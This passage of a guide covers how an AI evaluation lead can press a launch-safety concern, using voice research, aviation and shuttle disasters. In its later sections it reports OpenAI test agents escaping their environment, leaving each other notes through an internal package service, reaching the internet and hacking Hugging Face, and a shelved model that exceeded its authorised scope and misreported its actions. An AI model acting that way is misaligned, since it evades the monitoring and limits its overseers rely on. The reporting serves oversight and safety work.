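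However, privacy has drawbacks that matter more for a safety concern than for an ordinary suggestion. RSM points out that one-to-one conversations lose the benefit of thinking as a group. At the review, an engineer could correct the estimate of 12 days and a lawyer could explain what section 4.5 allows, but the chief executive hears only the lead's version in private. A private conversation also leaves little record. If the chief executive says "leave it with me" in a corridor, nobody else knows that the lead raised anything, and the review may go ahead as though everyone agreed.

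Isaakyan and colleagues measured endorsement, so their results don't show which setting leads to more action. People who usually speak up in public may bring about more change in the long run, even though managers react less favourably to them at the time.

The lead can raise the concern with the chief executive in a private written message, which avoids embarrassing them in front of colleagues and leaves a dated record. The lead can then ask whoever runs the launch review to put section 4.2 on the agenda, and tell the chief executive in advance what the item will cover. At the review, colleagues can still correct any factual errors, and the minutes will record what the company decided.

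If no answer has come by the day of the review, there is much less reason to keep the matter private. The lead has already given the chief executive a chance to deal with it quietly, and the review may be the last time everyone involved is in the same room. The lead could ask, "Has anyone decided whether we meet section 4.2?" Asking this is awkward but doesn't accuse anyone, and the whole group will learn from a truthful answer whether the matter has been decided.

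### Waiting for a better moment

Some silence is deliberate and sensible. *How strategic silence enables employee voice to be valued and rewarded* (Parke, Tangirala and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "strategic silence" for intentionally withholding ideas or concerns that would be untimely. An employee might hold back because the issue isn't relevant yet, the case isn't ready, or the listener is in no position to respond. Parke told Knowledge at Wharton that employees do this "for strategic reasons, for performance reasons."

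Parke and colleagues collected real examples in a qualitative study, then tested the idea in two multi-source field surveys and a preregistered online experiment. When employees practised strategic silence, managers rated what they did say as higher in quality. Those employees also received better performance evaluations and rewards.

These benefits go to the speaker and don't show that waiting solves more problems. Managers' ratings are a poor test of that, because managers can judge only what they hear. An employee who holds back a warning until it is useless may get no worse a review, since the manager may never learn of the warning. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, also objects that managers come to rely on employees to screen out weaker concerns. It describes holding back as stressful and cites research suggesting that women feel more pressure than men to do it.

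By Parke and colleagues' standards, the lead has little reason to wait. The concern is relevant because the model has crossed the threshold and the launch has a date, and it is ready because the lead has documents showing the conflict. The remaining standard is whether the chief executive is able to pay attention. If the chief executive is about to go on stage, the lead could sensibly wait until the afternoon. Waiting until next week for a better mood would be a mistake, because by then the lead's request would cost the company more.

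Suppose leaders have a 40 percent chance of agreeing to the request if the lead makes it before 10 May, when the engineers could still finish on time. After that date, the lead has to ask leaders to postpone the launch, and the chance falls to 20 percent. The lead expects the chief executive to be in a better mood on Tuesday 12 May, which would raise the chance from 20 to 30 percent.

Chance of agreement after waiting = 20% × 1.5 = 30%

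That is still worse than 40 percent. The better moment would have to double the chance of agreement to make up for the lost time. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever waiting makes the request harder to grant.

Waiting makes more sense when it leaves leaders with the same options. If the launch were six months away, for example, the lead could hold the concern for a week until a planning meeting. Before waiting, the lead should list what leaders could still do today and check that each item will still be possible later.

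### A schedule for the 18 days

The schedule below works backwards from the launch on Friday 22 May. It also assumes that the company will tell customers the launch date on Monday 18 May and hold the launch review on Tuesday 19 May. It allows four days to test a substitute safeguard, and two days to either restrict the release to a small group or switch off the dangerous capability.

| Date | Days left | What the lead does | What leaders can still change |
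|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 4 May | 18 | Shows the boss the request, sends it to the chief executive and the head of engineering, and starts the repeat test | Everything, including keeping both the safeguard and the date |
| Tue 5 May | 17 | Checks that the chief executive has seen the request | The same |
| Wed 6 May | 16 | Asks engineering which two people could start by the weekend | The same |
| Thu 7 May | 15 | Sends out the repeat result, whatever it is | The same |
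| Fri 8 May | 14 | Gets the chief executive's answer and confirms it in writing | Last working day to assign the two engineers |
| Sat 9 and Sun 10 May | 13–12 | Checks that the engineers have started | **Sunday is the last day they can start and still finish by launch** |
| Mon 11 May | 11 | If they haven't started, asks for a postponement or an equivalent safeguard | The date or the choice of safeguard |
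| Tue 12 and Wed 13 May | 10–9 | Asks whoever interprets the framework what would count as equivalent | The same |
| Thu 14 May | 8 | Asks for a final choice of substitute, if leaders want one | **Last day to choose a substitute and test it before the review** |
| Fri 15 May | 7 | Starts testing the substitute, or asks again for a postponement | **Last day to postpone before customers hear the date** |
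| Sat 16 and Sun 17 May | 6–5 | Lets the test run | Postponement or a restricted release |
| Mon 18 May | 4 | Sends the result to everyone attending the review | The same, but customers will notice a delay |
| Tue 19 May | 3 | Asks the review to record its decision on section 4.2 | Last planned meeting at which leaders can decide together |
| Wed 20 May | 2 | Checks any restrictions with the engineers | **Last day to start restricting the release** |
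| Thu 21 May | 1 | Compares the written decision with what is about to launch | Only a full postponement |
| Fri 22 May | 0 | Tells the chief executive before the launch if the two don't match | **A full postponement until the model goes live; after that, only withdrawal** |

If the chief executive says yes on Friday 8 May but the engineers wait until Monday 11 May to start, they will finish on Saturday 23 May, one day after the launch. The lead therefore needs the chief executive to agree to a start date as well.

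The launch review, which seems the natural place to raise a launch problem, comes nine days after the last chance to keep both the safeguard and the date. A lead who waited until then to raise the concern would be asking leaders to choose between disappointing customers and launching without the required safeguard. If asked two weeks earlier, they might have agreed quite easily to lend two engineers.

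In the invented company, even a restricted release could break section 4.2, so the lead should ask for a ruling on that before Wednesday 20 May. The company can still choose to restrict the release up to two days before launch, so this may be a tempting late compromise. OpenAI did something similar with Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities.

Some models have no launch date to count back from. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff were using a model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, although the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An evaluation lead worried about such a model should ask when staff will first get access to it, or when it will first run with less supervision, and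 count back from that date. If staff are already using it, the lead can ask leaders to restrict that use now and set a date for deciding whether to lift the restriction.

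## Finding allies and raising a rejected concern again

Suppose the chief executive replies on Friday 8 May that the launch will go ahead as planned, even though the evaluation lead made a specific request to the right person in good time. The rejection may not be final, because people in authority sometimes reject an idea when they first hear it and accept it months later, after others have taken it up.

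### How rejected ideas survive

Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021), in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, followed a multidisciplinary healthcare team for 31 months and tracked 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more authority. Most of the ideas were rejected immediately, but the team eventually carried out 49 that had seemed to fail. Since "most" means at least 105 of the 208, the team carried out between 24 and 47 percent of the rejected ideas.

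Other members of the team kept these ideas alive, a process that Satterstrom and colleagues call voice cultivation. They describe five ways of doing it:

- Amplifying means repeating someone's idea later and giving them credit for it.
- Developing means asking questions or adding details that make the idea clearer.
- Legitimising means vouching for the idea, for example by pointing out that it has worked elsewhere.
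- Exemplifying means producing early evidence that the idea has merit.
- Issue-raising means drawing attention to a problem that still needs solving.

In the launch example, a security engineer could amplify the request by mentioning at Monday's planning meeting that the lead's question about section 4.2 is still open. An engineering manager could develop it by working out which two people are free. Someone else could provide early evidence by spending an afternoon getting harmful answers past the proposed substitute filter. None of this requires the lead to speak again, which helps if the chief executive has begun to see the safeguard as one person's preoccupation.

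Satterstrom and colleagues recorded the ideas as events unfolded, but they studied only one team. Good ideas may also both attract more support and be easier to carry out, so the support may not explain why the 49 survived. The biggest difference from the launch is that a clinic can still adopt an idea in its twentieth month that somebody suggested in its second, while a safeguard the AI company approves in June comes too late for anyone harmed in May.

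Jennifer Howard-Grenville's *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007) covers an even longer period. It draws on observation, interviews and archives spanning six years at a high-tech manufacturer, where a group of employees wanted engineers to consider the environment when designing new manufacturing processes. The group's pattern of moves changed a great deal over those years. Howard-Grenville attributes this to the group gradually building up assets and adjusting its moves after seeing how earlier ones had gone.

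An evaluation team's assets might include a contact in product planning, or a record of past warnings that turned out to be right. The lead can't build these in two weeks, but may be able to get help from a colleague who already has them. Whatever happens on 22 May, the lead can also start building them for the next model. For example, the lead could ask for a check of section 4.2 before anyone sets a launch date, when a missing safeguard could be added to the plan without disrupting it.

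### What a refusal does to later speaking up

Employees whose concerns are rejected may not speak up again. King, Ryan and Van Dyne (2019) argue in *Voice Resilience* that whether employees keep speaking up after a manager turns down a suggestion depends partly on how the manager explains the refusal. Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues write in *Voice is not enough* that frontline healthcare staff whose ideas are not acted on are more likely to burn out and less likely to take part in later efforts at change.

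This affects the search for allies as well as the lead's own morale. A colleague who shrugs at the missing safeguard may have raised a similar problem last year and heard nothing back. The lead can ask, "Have you tried this before, and what happened?" The answer may reveal a past objection from the chief executive, and the colleague may be more willing to help once someone has taken the earlier attempt seriously.

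The lead should also ask the chief executive for the reason, perhaps with "What would have to be different for you to hold the launch?" A curt refusal is discouraging partly because it leaves the lead guessing why. If the chief executive explains, the lead will know what to work on or learn that the concern has a good answer.

### Choosing allies

The most useful allies can do something the lead can't. Some have authority, such as the head of engineering, who could assign two people to the safeguard without waiting for anyone to change the launch date. Others have expertise. A second evaluator could check whether the score of 71 is sound, and a security engineer could judge whether a substitute is equivalent.

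An ally may also control a step that the company has to complete before launch. For example, somebody has to approve the pre-release report that California's SB 53 requires. If a draft implies that the safeguard works, the lawyer reviewing it has a professional reason to ask whether it does. A release manager who has to sign a checklist is in a similar position. These people may have no strong views on AI risk, but they can properly refuse to confirm something false.

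Potential allies may need a different reason to help than the one that motivates the person raising the concern. In *Pitching for social change*, Wickert and De Bakker (2018) studied people who promote corporate social responsibility inside companies and have to win over colleagues who are not very sensitive to the moral side of the issue. They treat selling as a relationship in which sellers' view of their own role affects how they approach those colleagues. Lauche and Erez (2023) also study the relations between the people involved in issue selling, not only what the seller does. A lead who sees themselves as the company's conscience may approach the release manager with a moral argument, when "I don't want you to sign something that turns out to be wrong" would be kinder and probably more effective.

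Allies with different motives may stop supporting the request at different points. If the head of engineering supports it mainly to get more staff, that support may fade once the staff arrive, even if the safeguard is still late. Many people will also offer support in private and then stay silent during the launch review. The lead should therefore ask each ally to do something specific, such as telling the review that the substitute failed their test.

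Agreement is weaker evidence when everyone relies on the same source. If five colleagues are alarmed after reading the lead's summary, their agreement still rests on one test result. The lead would learn more by giving one evaluator the raw results, without the lead's conclusion, and asking what they show. If that evaluator finds a fault, the lead avoids the embarrassment of raising a flawed concern again.

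At some companies, outside evaluators are now potential allies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators who would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Checking a framework obligation would be close to their main task. However, the lead should get written confirmation of what employees may share with them. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff that autumn, and they and the company disagree about whether their outside contacts were the real reason.

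### When to raise it again

Raising a concern again is easier to justify when something has changed since the first attempt. The change should also address the reason for the refusal. For example, a chief executive who refused because of worries about a competitor won't care much about a third run of the same test.

| Why the chief executive refused | What would justify returning | Who could bring it |
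|---|---|---|
| "The test might be wrong" | A repeat result, or a check of the method | An evaluator who did not run the first test |
| "We can't spare anyone" | Two named people and what their current projects would lose | The head of engineering |
| "The substitute is good enough" | An attempt to get past the substitute | A security engineer |
| "Section 4.2 doesn't cover a launch like this" | A written interpretation | Whoever interprets the framework |
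| "We'd lose customers to a rival" | An estimate of what a short delay would cost | The head of product |
| No reason | A request for one | The lead |

The chief executive may also have refused for a reason they would rather not give, such as a promise to an investor. If the lead fully answers the stated objection and immediately hears a new one, evidence alone probably won't change the decision.

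The request will also change from Monday 11 May, when the lead will be asking for a postponement or an equivalent safeguard. These are new decisions for the chief executive, who may agree to one despite having refused to move the engineers. The lead can acknowledge the earlier answer: "You decided on Friday not to reassign anyone. That means the safeguard won't be ready, so I need to ask what we'll do instead."

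If neither the evidence nor the decision has changed, repeating a concern may start to damage the lead's credibility. None of these researchers identified how many attempts it takes, and the number surely varies with the leader and the stakes. A rough calculation can still illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that sending the same message a third time would raise the chance of delaying the launch by 2 percentage points. It would also irritate the chief executive, who would then be 5 points less likely to act on each of the four other concerns the lead expects to raise this year.

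Gain on this launch = 2 points

Loss on later concerns = 4 × 5 = 20 points

The third message is worth sending only if this launch matters more than ten times as much as each later concern. That might be true if the launch lacks a misuse safeguard, and a lead who expects serious harm could reasonably accept becoming a nuisance. A late document probably doesn't justify a third message. A new test result that raises the chance by 15 points and irritates nobody is a much better reason to write.

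A reminder is reasonable even without new evidence if the chief executive promised to reconsider by a certain date or never answered. If there was a promise, the lead can mention it by saying, "You said you'd look at this again on Tuesday." If the answer was a clear and informed no, the lead may do better to take the concern to someone with the authority to review it than to keep asking the chief executive.

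### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees can also speak as a group. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It later had 1,171 signers. They warned that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone.

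The signers asked the US government only to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted slowing down to be possible later but, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, did not ask anyone to slow down right away.

Senior leaders also signed the shared text, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Some signers wanted more than it contained. In the personal comments published with it, OpenAI's Leo Gao called for coordination to slow what he described as a "deadly race", and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. More than a thousand people could sign partly because the common request was modest.

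According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing with potentially pacing development and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. On the day the letter came out, Altman said in a podcast interview that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, though he linked this to the escaped models.

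Larger commitments followed in September. Amodei called for slowing the rate at which AI models improve, and within 24 hours leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Amodei gives two reasons other than the letter for his change of mind. AI had advanced quickly since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also cites the hack, along with gradually growing public concern and evidence of people trying to misuse AI for biological weapons. The leaders spoke out days after Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew wide attention.

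The letter's clearest influence was on the wording others used. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Jasmine Wang of OpenAI coined "pacing" in this sense, according to her and two colleagues. The signers put the word in their title, and Amodei used the same phrase for his September essay and linked it to the letter's website. The letter may also have shown executives that senior people at rival companies shared their worry, which Schulman gave as his reason for signing. But executives who know a rival is worried still can't be sure it will slow down.

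The signers were addressing the federal government, which did not give them what they had asked for. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The nearest thing to international cooperation was a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though no evidence links it to the letter. Amodei welcomed the hotline in November, along with other steps towards cooperation.

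Leaders' praise for the letter is weak evidence that employees had persuaded them, since several of those leaders had signed it. The leaders may also have had other motives. Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies issued their warnings partly to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules.

### A joint request about one obligation

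A public letter on general policy and a joint internal request need different signers. The number of signers matters for a letter because a long list shows a government or the public that a worry is common among experts. Each signer only needs to agree with the statement, so a researcher who has never seen a particular model can sign in good conscience.

A thousand signatures would be almost useless for a request about section 4.2 if only four people had seen the test results. The lead needs the few people who can confirm the facts or carry out the decision. There is usually no reason to publish the request, which contains confidential results and possibly details that would help someone misuse the model. The chief executive can grant the request within a day, whereas an international effort to pace AI could take years and depends on many governments.

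An executive who signed the letter could even quote its sentence about competition when refusing the request. The lead can reply that the company made the promise in section 4.2 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

Suppose the chief executive has refused to reassign anyone, and by Wednesday 13 May three people are ready to write together:

> Please decide by the end of Thursday 14 May whether to postpone the 22 May launch or name an equivalent safeguard under section 4.5. Each of us is vouching only for our own part. The evaluation lead confirms that the model scored 71 on the first test and 70 on the repeat, against a limit of 60. The safeguard engineer estimates that the work would finish on 26 May, even with two more people from tomorrow. The release manager must confirm compliance with section 4.2 before launch and currently can't. If any of this is wrong, please tell us which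 part.

The chief executive can't dismiss the concern as one evaluator's anxiety, because the engineer and the release manager each supplied a fact the lead couldn't. Limiting what each signer vouches for also avoids a common problem with petitions, where people sign claims they haven't checked. If the engineer's estimate turns out to be too pessimistic, the test scores won't be affected.

### Whether a group makes leaders more stubborn

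The main objection to recruiting allies is that a coalition can look like a faction. A chief executive who might have quietly changed course when one person raised a concern may feel cornered when three people do, and start wondering who organised them. The executive may also worry that giving way would encourage more petitions.

The evidence on whether a joint request works better is indirect, because none of these researchers compared the same request from one person and from a group. A joint message comes with an audience, so it could make a manager as defensive as the public remarks that Isaakyan and colleagues studied. But the hospital managers whom Dutton and colleagues studied often involved peers and superiors when they sold an issue, and colleagues' support was central to the ideas that survived in the healthcare team that Satterstrom studied.

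A joint appeal can arouse suspicion, as it did in Washington in September. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). But both men were responding to companies that might profit from the rules they wanted. Three employees asking for a delay have much less to gain, so a chief executive would have less reason to suspect their motives.

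Whether the group seems like a faction probably depends on how it behaves. The risk is lower if the lead has already asked alone and the chief executive knows that others are checking the facts. It also helps to invite someone who favours the launch to look for mistakes. A private chat channel where the signers also complain about the chief executive would justify the suspicion, and someone would eventually forward the messages.

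If the chief executive reacts badly to groups, the allies can write separately, each about their own work. The healthcare team's ideas could return this way, through different people on different occasions. But the allies should not pretend they haven't spoken to each other. A chief executive who finds the same phrases in three supposedly independent messages will trust all three people less than if they had signed one letter.

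## When leaders hear a warning and do not act

By Wednesday 13 May, the chief executive has heard about the missing safeguard from the evaluation lead and then from three colleagues writing together. If the launch still goes ahead, it will be despite these warnings. Recordings of real accidents suggest that people usually do speak up, although much of the advice on speaking up assumes that disasters happen when nobody does.

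### Warnings on the flight deck

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyses transcripts of 172 aviation accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants coded 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers, marking each one that raised a danger and how others responded. Crew members raised a danger in all but two of the accidents.

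The finding shows that a spoken warning often fails to prevent an accident. It doesn't show that crews mentioned nearly everything that worried them, because a single remark was enough for an accident to count, and the researchers couldn't know what people had noticed but kept to themselves.

In 82 accidents, the crew responded well to every warning, by agreeing with it or acting on it. In 33, they repeatedly ignored or dismissed warnings, and they listened less to junior members than to captains. On Kalitta flight 808, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were trying to spot a strobe light for the landing. The plane stalled and crashed. The others were busy rather than hostile to the engineer, and an executive might be similarly busy during a launch.

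Even when a captain listened well, the crew did not always act in time. When the co-pilot of a US Air Force plane remarked on the number of birds, the captain agreed, but the crew reacted too late to avoid them.

All these flights ended in accidents, so the study leaves out flights that landed safely because a first officer's warning worked, and it can't show how often warnings succeed. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) partly addressed this gap by including near misses among its 45 transcripts. It distinguishes listeners who act on a warning or try to work out what it means from those who dismiss it or show only "token engagement". *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) analysed 412 incidents and found that good listening helped crews regain an accurate picture of their situation, which made the incidents less severe.

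Pilots share the danger with whoever warns them and often learn within minutes whether the warning was right. A chief executive deciding on a launch may never be in danger and may not learn for months whether a warning was right. Leaders at AI companies could therefore be worse than pilots at listening to warnings, although none of these researchers tested that.

### Why managers turn warnings away

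Some managers reject input because it makes them feel incompetent. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found in a field study that managers who doubted they could live up to their role asked employees for less input, and employees then spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants gave harsher evaluations of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to carry out the employee's suggestion. The researchers traced this reaction to defensiveness.

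A manager can also be confident but unable to do much. In *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* (2019), Elad Sherf, Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Vijaya Venkataramani argue that managers avoid asking for input when they have little control over their own work, and when they feel they must concentrate on short-term results. If a manager can't change a launch date, hearing another reason to change it only adds to their worries. A manager also has little reason to put effort into a change now if its benefit would come after the next performance review.

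Both groups of researchers were mainly interested in ordinary suggestions for improvement, and Sherf and colleagues studied whether managers asked for input, not how they treated unsolicited warnings. The explanations are still useful because they call for different replies. If the head of product seems defensive, the lead can point out what has changed since the head approved the plan by saying, for example, "The test result came in after you set the date." This lets the head change course without admitting a mistake. If the head of product lacks control, reassurance won't help. The lead should ask who could move the date and whether the head would support the request to that person.

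### Challenger and the burden of proof

Leaders can also hear a warning and demand more proof than anyone could supply. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer Morton Thiokol, wrote to Robert Lund, its vice-president for engineering. Boisjoly warned that if a joint failed, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked the company to assign a team to fix the joint as its first priority. Thiokol set up a team, but in October another engineer began a memo with "HELP!" and complained that the team faced constant delays.

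On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing temperatures forecast overnight before the launch, Thiokol's engineers and managers spoke with NASA by teleconference. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves for about half an hour. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had received Boisjoly's memo six months earlier, joined three other managers in recommending the launch, over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

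Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to show that it was safe.

This reversal can decide the outcome when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the engineers think there is a 40 percent chance that a launch is unsafe. The shuttle stays on the ground if NASA requires 95 percent confidence that the launch is safe, but it flies if NASA requires 95 percent confidence that the launch is unsafe before stopping it. The two rules lead to opposite decisions whenever the estimated chance that the launch is unsafe is between 5 and 95 percent.

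NASA's managers could reasonably doubt the engineers' claim that cold was the cause, because O-rings had also suffered damage on a launch at 75°F. The Rogers Commission later made the pattern much clearer by including the flights without damage. Only three of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. An evaluation lead who shows only the failed test could have the same problem, and could make the case clearer by adding that the last three models scored below 50 on the same test and this one scored 71.

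Section 4.2 also gives the lead an advantage that Thiokol's engineers had lost by the end of that evening. It bars the release unless the safeguard works, so those who want to launch have to show that it does. If the chief executive asks, "Can you prove that someone will misuse it?", the lead can answer, "No, but we said we wouldn't launch without the safeguard. What do we have that shows it works?"

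The Rogers Commission also found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. Seventeen years later, in January 2003, foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they sent the request through engineering management instead of to the managers running the mission, and those managers took it as something the engineers would like rather than something the mission needed. NASA called off the effort to get pictures, and Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. A lead who asks the head of research about the safeguard could have a similar problem if the launch belongs to the head of product. It is safer to write to the person running the launch and say that the decision depends on the answer.

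### The warnings at OpenAI

In 2026, two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) made the warning public on 29 September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI had already published a technical report on the breach, covering what its staff and monitoring tools had detected beforehand. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. They used Artifactory, an internal service for supplying software packages, to leave notes for one another, and they also found ways to reach the internet through it.

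| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring during tests | Messages that the newspaper viewed |
| In reply | Executives said the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time | The newspaper's account of the exchange |
| Afterwards | OpenAI added no security measures in response | The two employees' word |
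| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's own report |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cyber test and advised that they did not need to stop the test | OpenAI's own report |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocked out Artifactory. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed testing | OpenAI's own report |
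| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's own report |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover its part in the breach, which it then disclosed | OpenAI's own report |

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company takes any safety report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security practices faster and said it had slowed some development. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

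The emails are good evidence that executives received a warning about monitoring. They are weaker evidence that executives could have foreseen this particular breach, because the public accounts don't show whether the employees mentioned agents escaping or attacking another company. The claim that no new measures followed also comes from the employees rather than the documents.

Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the people who investigated let the test continue.

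OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant, although an internal team had seen it in use in May and the on-call staff had traced the June alert to it. The leaders therefore fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests. Within about a day, the agents had found another way to the internet.

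OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than to stop it.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with concerns that staff raised with leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Staff were worried about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, a different problem from agents escaping tests. Some concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The company replied that it invests heavily in security. According to one of the sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, after the breach. If that is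 right, the company was able to reassign staff once leaders considered the problem urgent enough.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the executives who answered the emails ever heard about the May sightings or the June alert. Interviews with staff might settle that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to be able to conduct them.

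### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One covered whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other covered how it reported its own actions. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI attributed the decision to safety concerns that researchers had raised. Leaders therefore had both the researchers' concerns and test results they could compare with an earlier model's.

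Recent events probably made leaders easier to persuade, so it would be too simple to conclude that they ignore opinions and act on numbers. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the breach had happened only two months earlier and that Alabama's attorney general had since subpoenaed the company about it. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most advanced models after its newest model got past new safeguards and reached the internet.

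Holding back this model may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seemed. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so customers already had something new to use. By contrast, the executives who answered the two employees apparently thought that slower testing could delay releases.

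The evaluation lead can copy the comparison with an earlier model by writing, "This model scored 71, and the one we released in January scored 48." The comparison shows the chief executive that something has changed and makes it harder to dismiss the threshold of 60 as arbitrary.

### Four ways of not acting

Leaders who don't act rarely say so outright. The right next step depends on what they do instead.

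| Response | What the chief executive might say | What the lead can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "We're launching on the 22nd." | Ask whether the chief executive disputes the risk or accepts it, and record the answer |
| Delay | "Let's see where we are next week." | Ask what will happen if nobody decides, and propose that the launch wait until someone does |
| Delegation | "Take it up with the safeguards team." | Check that the team can stop the launch, and agree on a date for its answer |
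| Reinterpretation | "That's just how this test behaves." | Ask which result would count as a real problem, then test for it |

Leaders may refuse to act without answering the warning itself. OpenAI's executives reportedly told the two employees that tests had to keep moving to meet release dates. That explains the hurry but doesn't address whether monitoring was adequate. In the launch example, the lead could reply, "I understand that the date matters. Do you agree that the safeguard isn't working?" If the chief executive disagrees, they can look at the evidence together. If the chief executive agrees but wants to launch anyway, the company is knowingly accepting a risk, and the lead needs to find out whether section 4.5 allows it. If it doesn't, the lead should consider formal escalation.

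Delay can be reasonable, for instance while a repeat test finishes. But the model will launch on 22 May unless someone stops it, so postponing the decision favours launching. The lead can ask the release manager to withhold approval until the chief executive decides. If the chief executive then replies with a vague "next week", the launch is delayed too, which gives everyone a reason to settle the matter.

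Delegating a concern can look like progress even when the assigned team lacks the support to finish the job, as happened with Thiokol's O-ring team. The lead should ask whether the safeguards team has the people and authority to act, and whether the chief executive has told the team that it does.

Even a report made through an official channel may need following up. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, told The New York Times that his team reported a flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official programme, but the report stalled. It reached the right engineers only after he directly contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of security, according to 凤凰网. The lead could likewise follow up with a named engineer two days after the chief executive hands the matter over.

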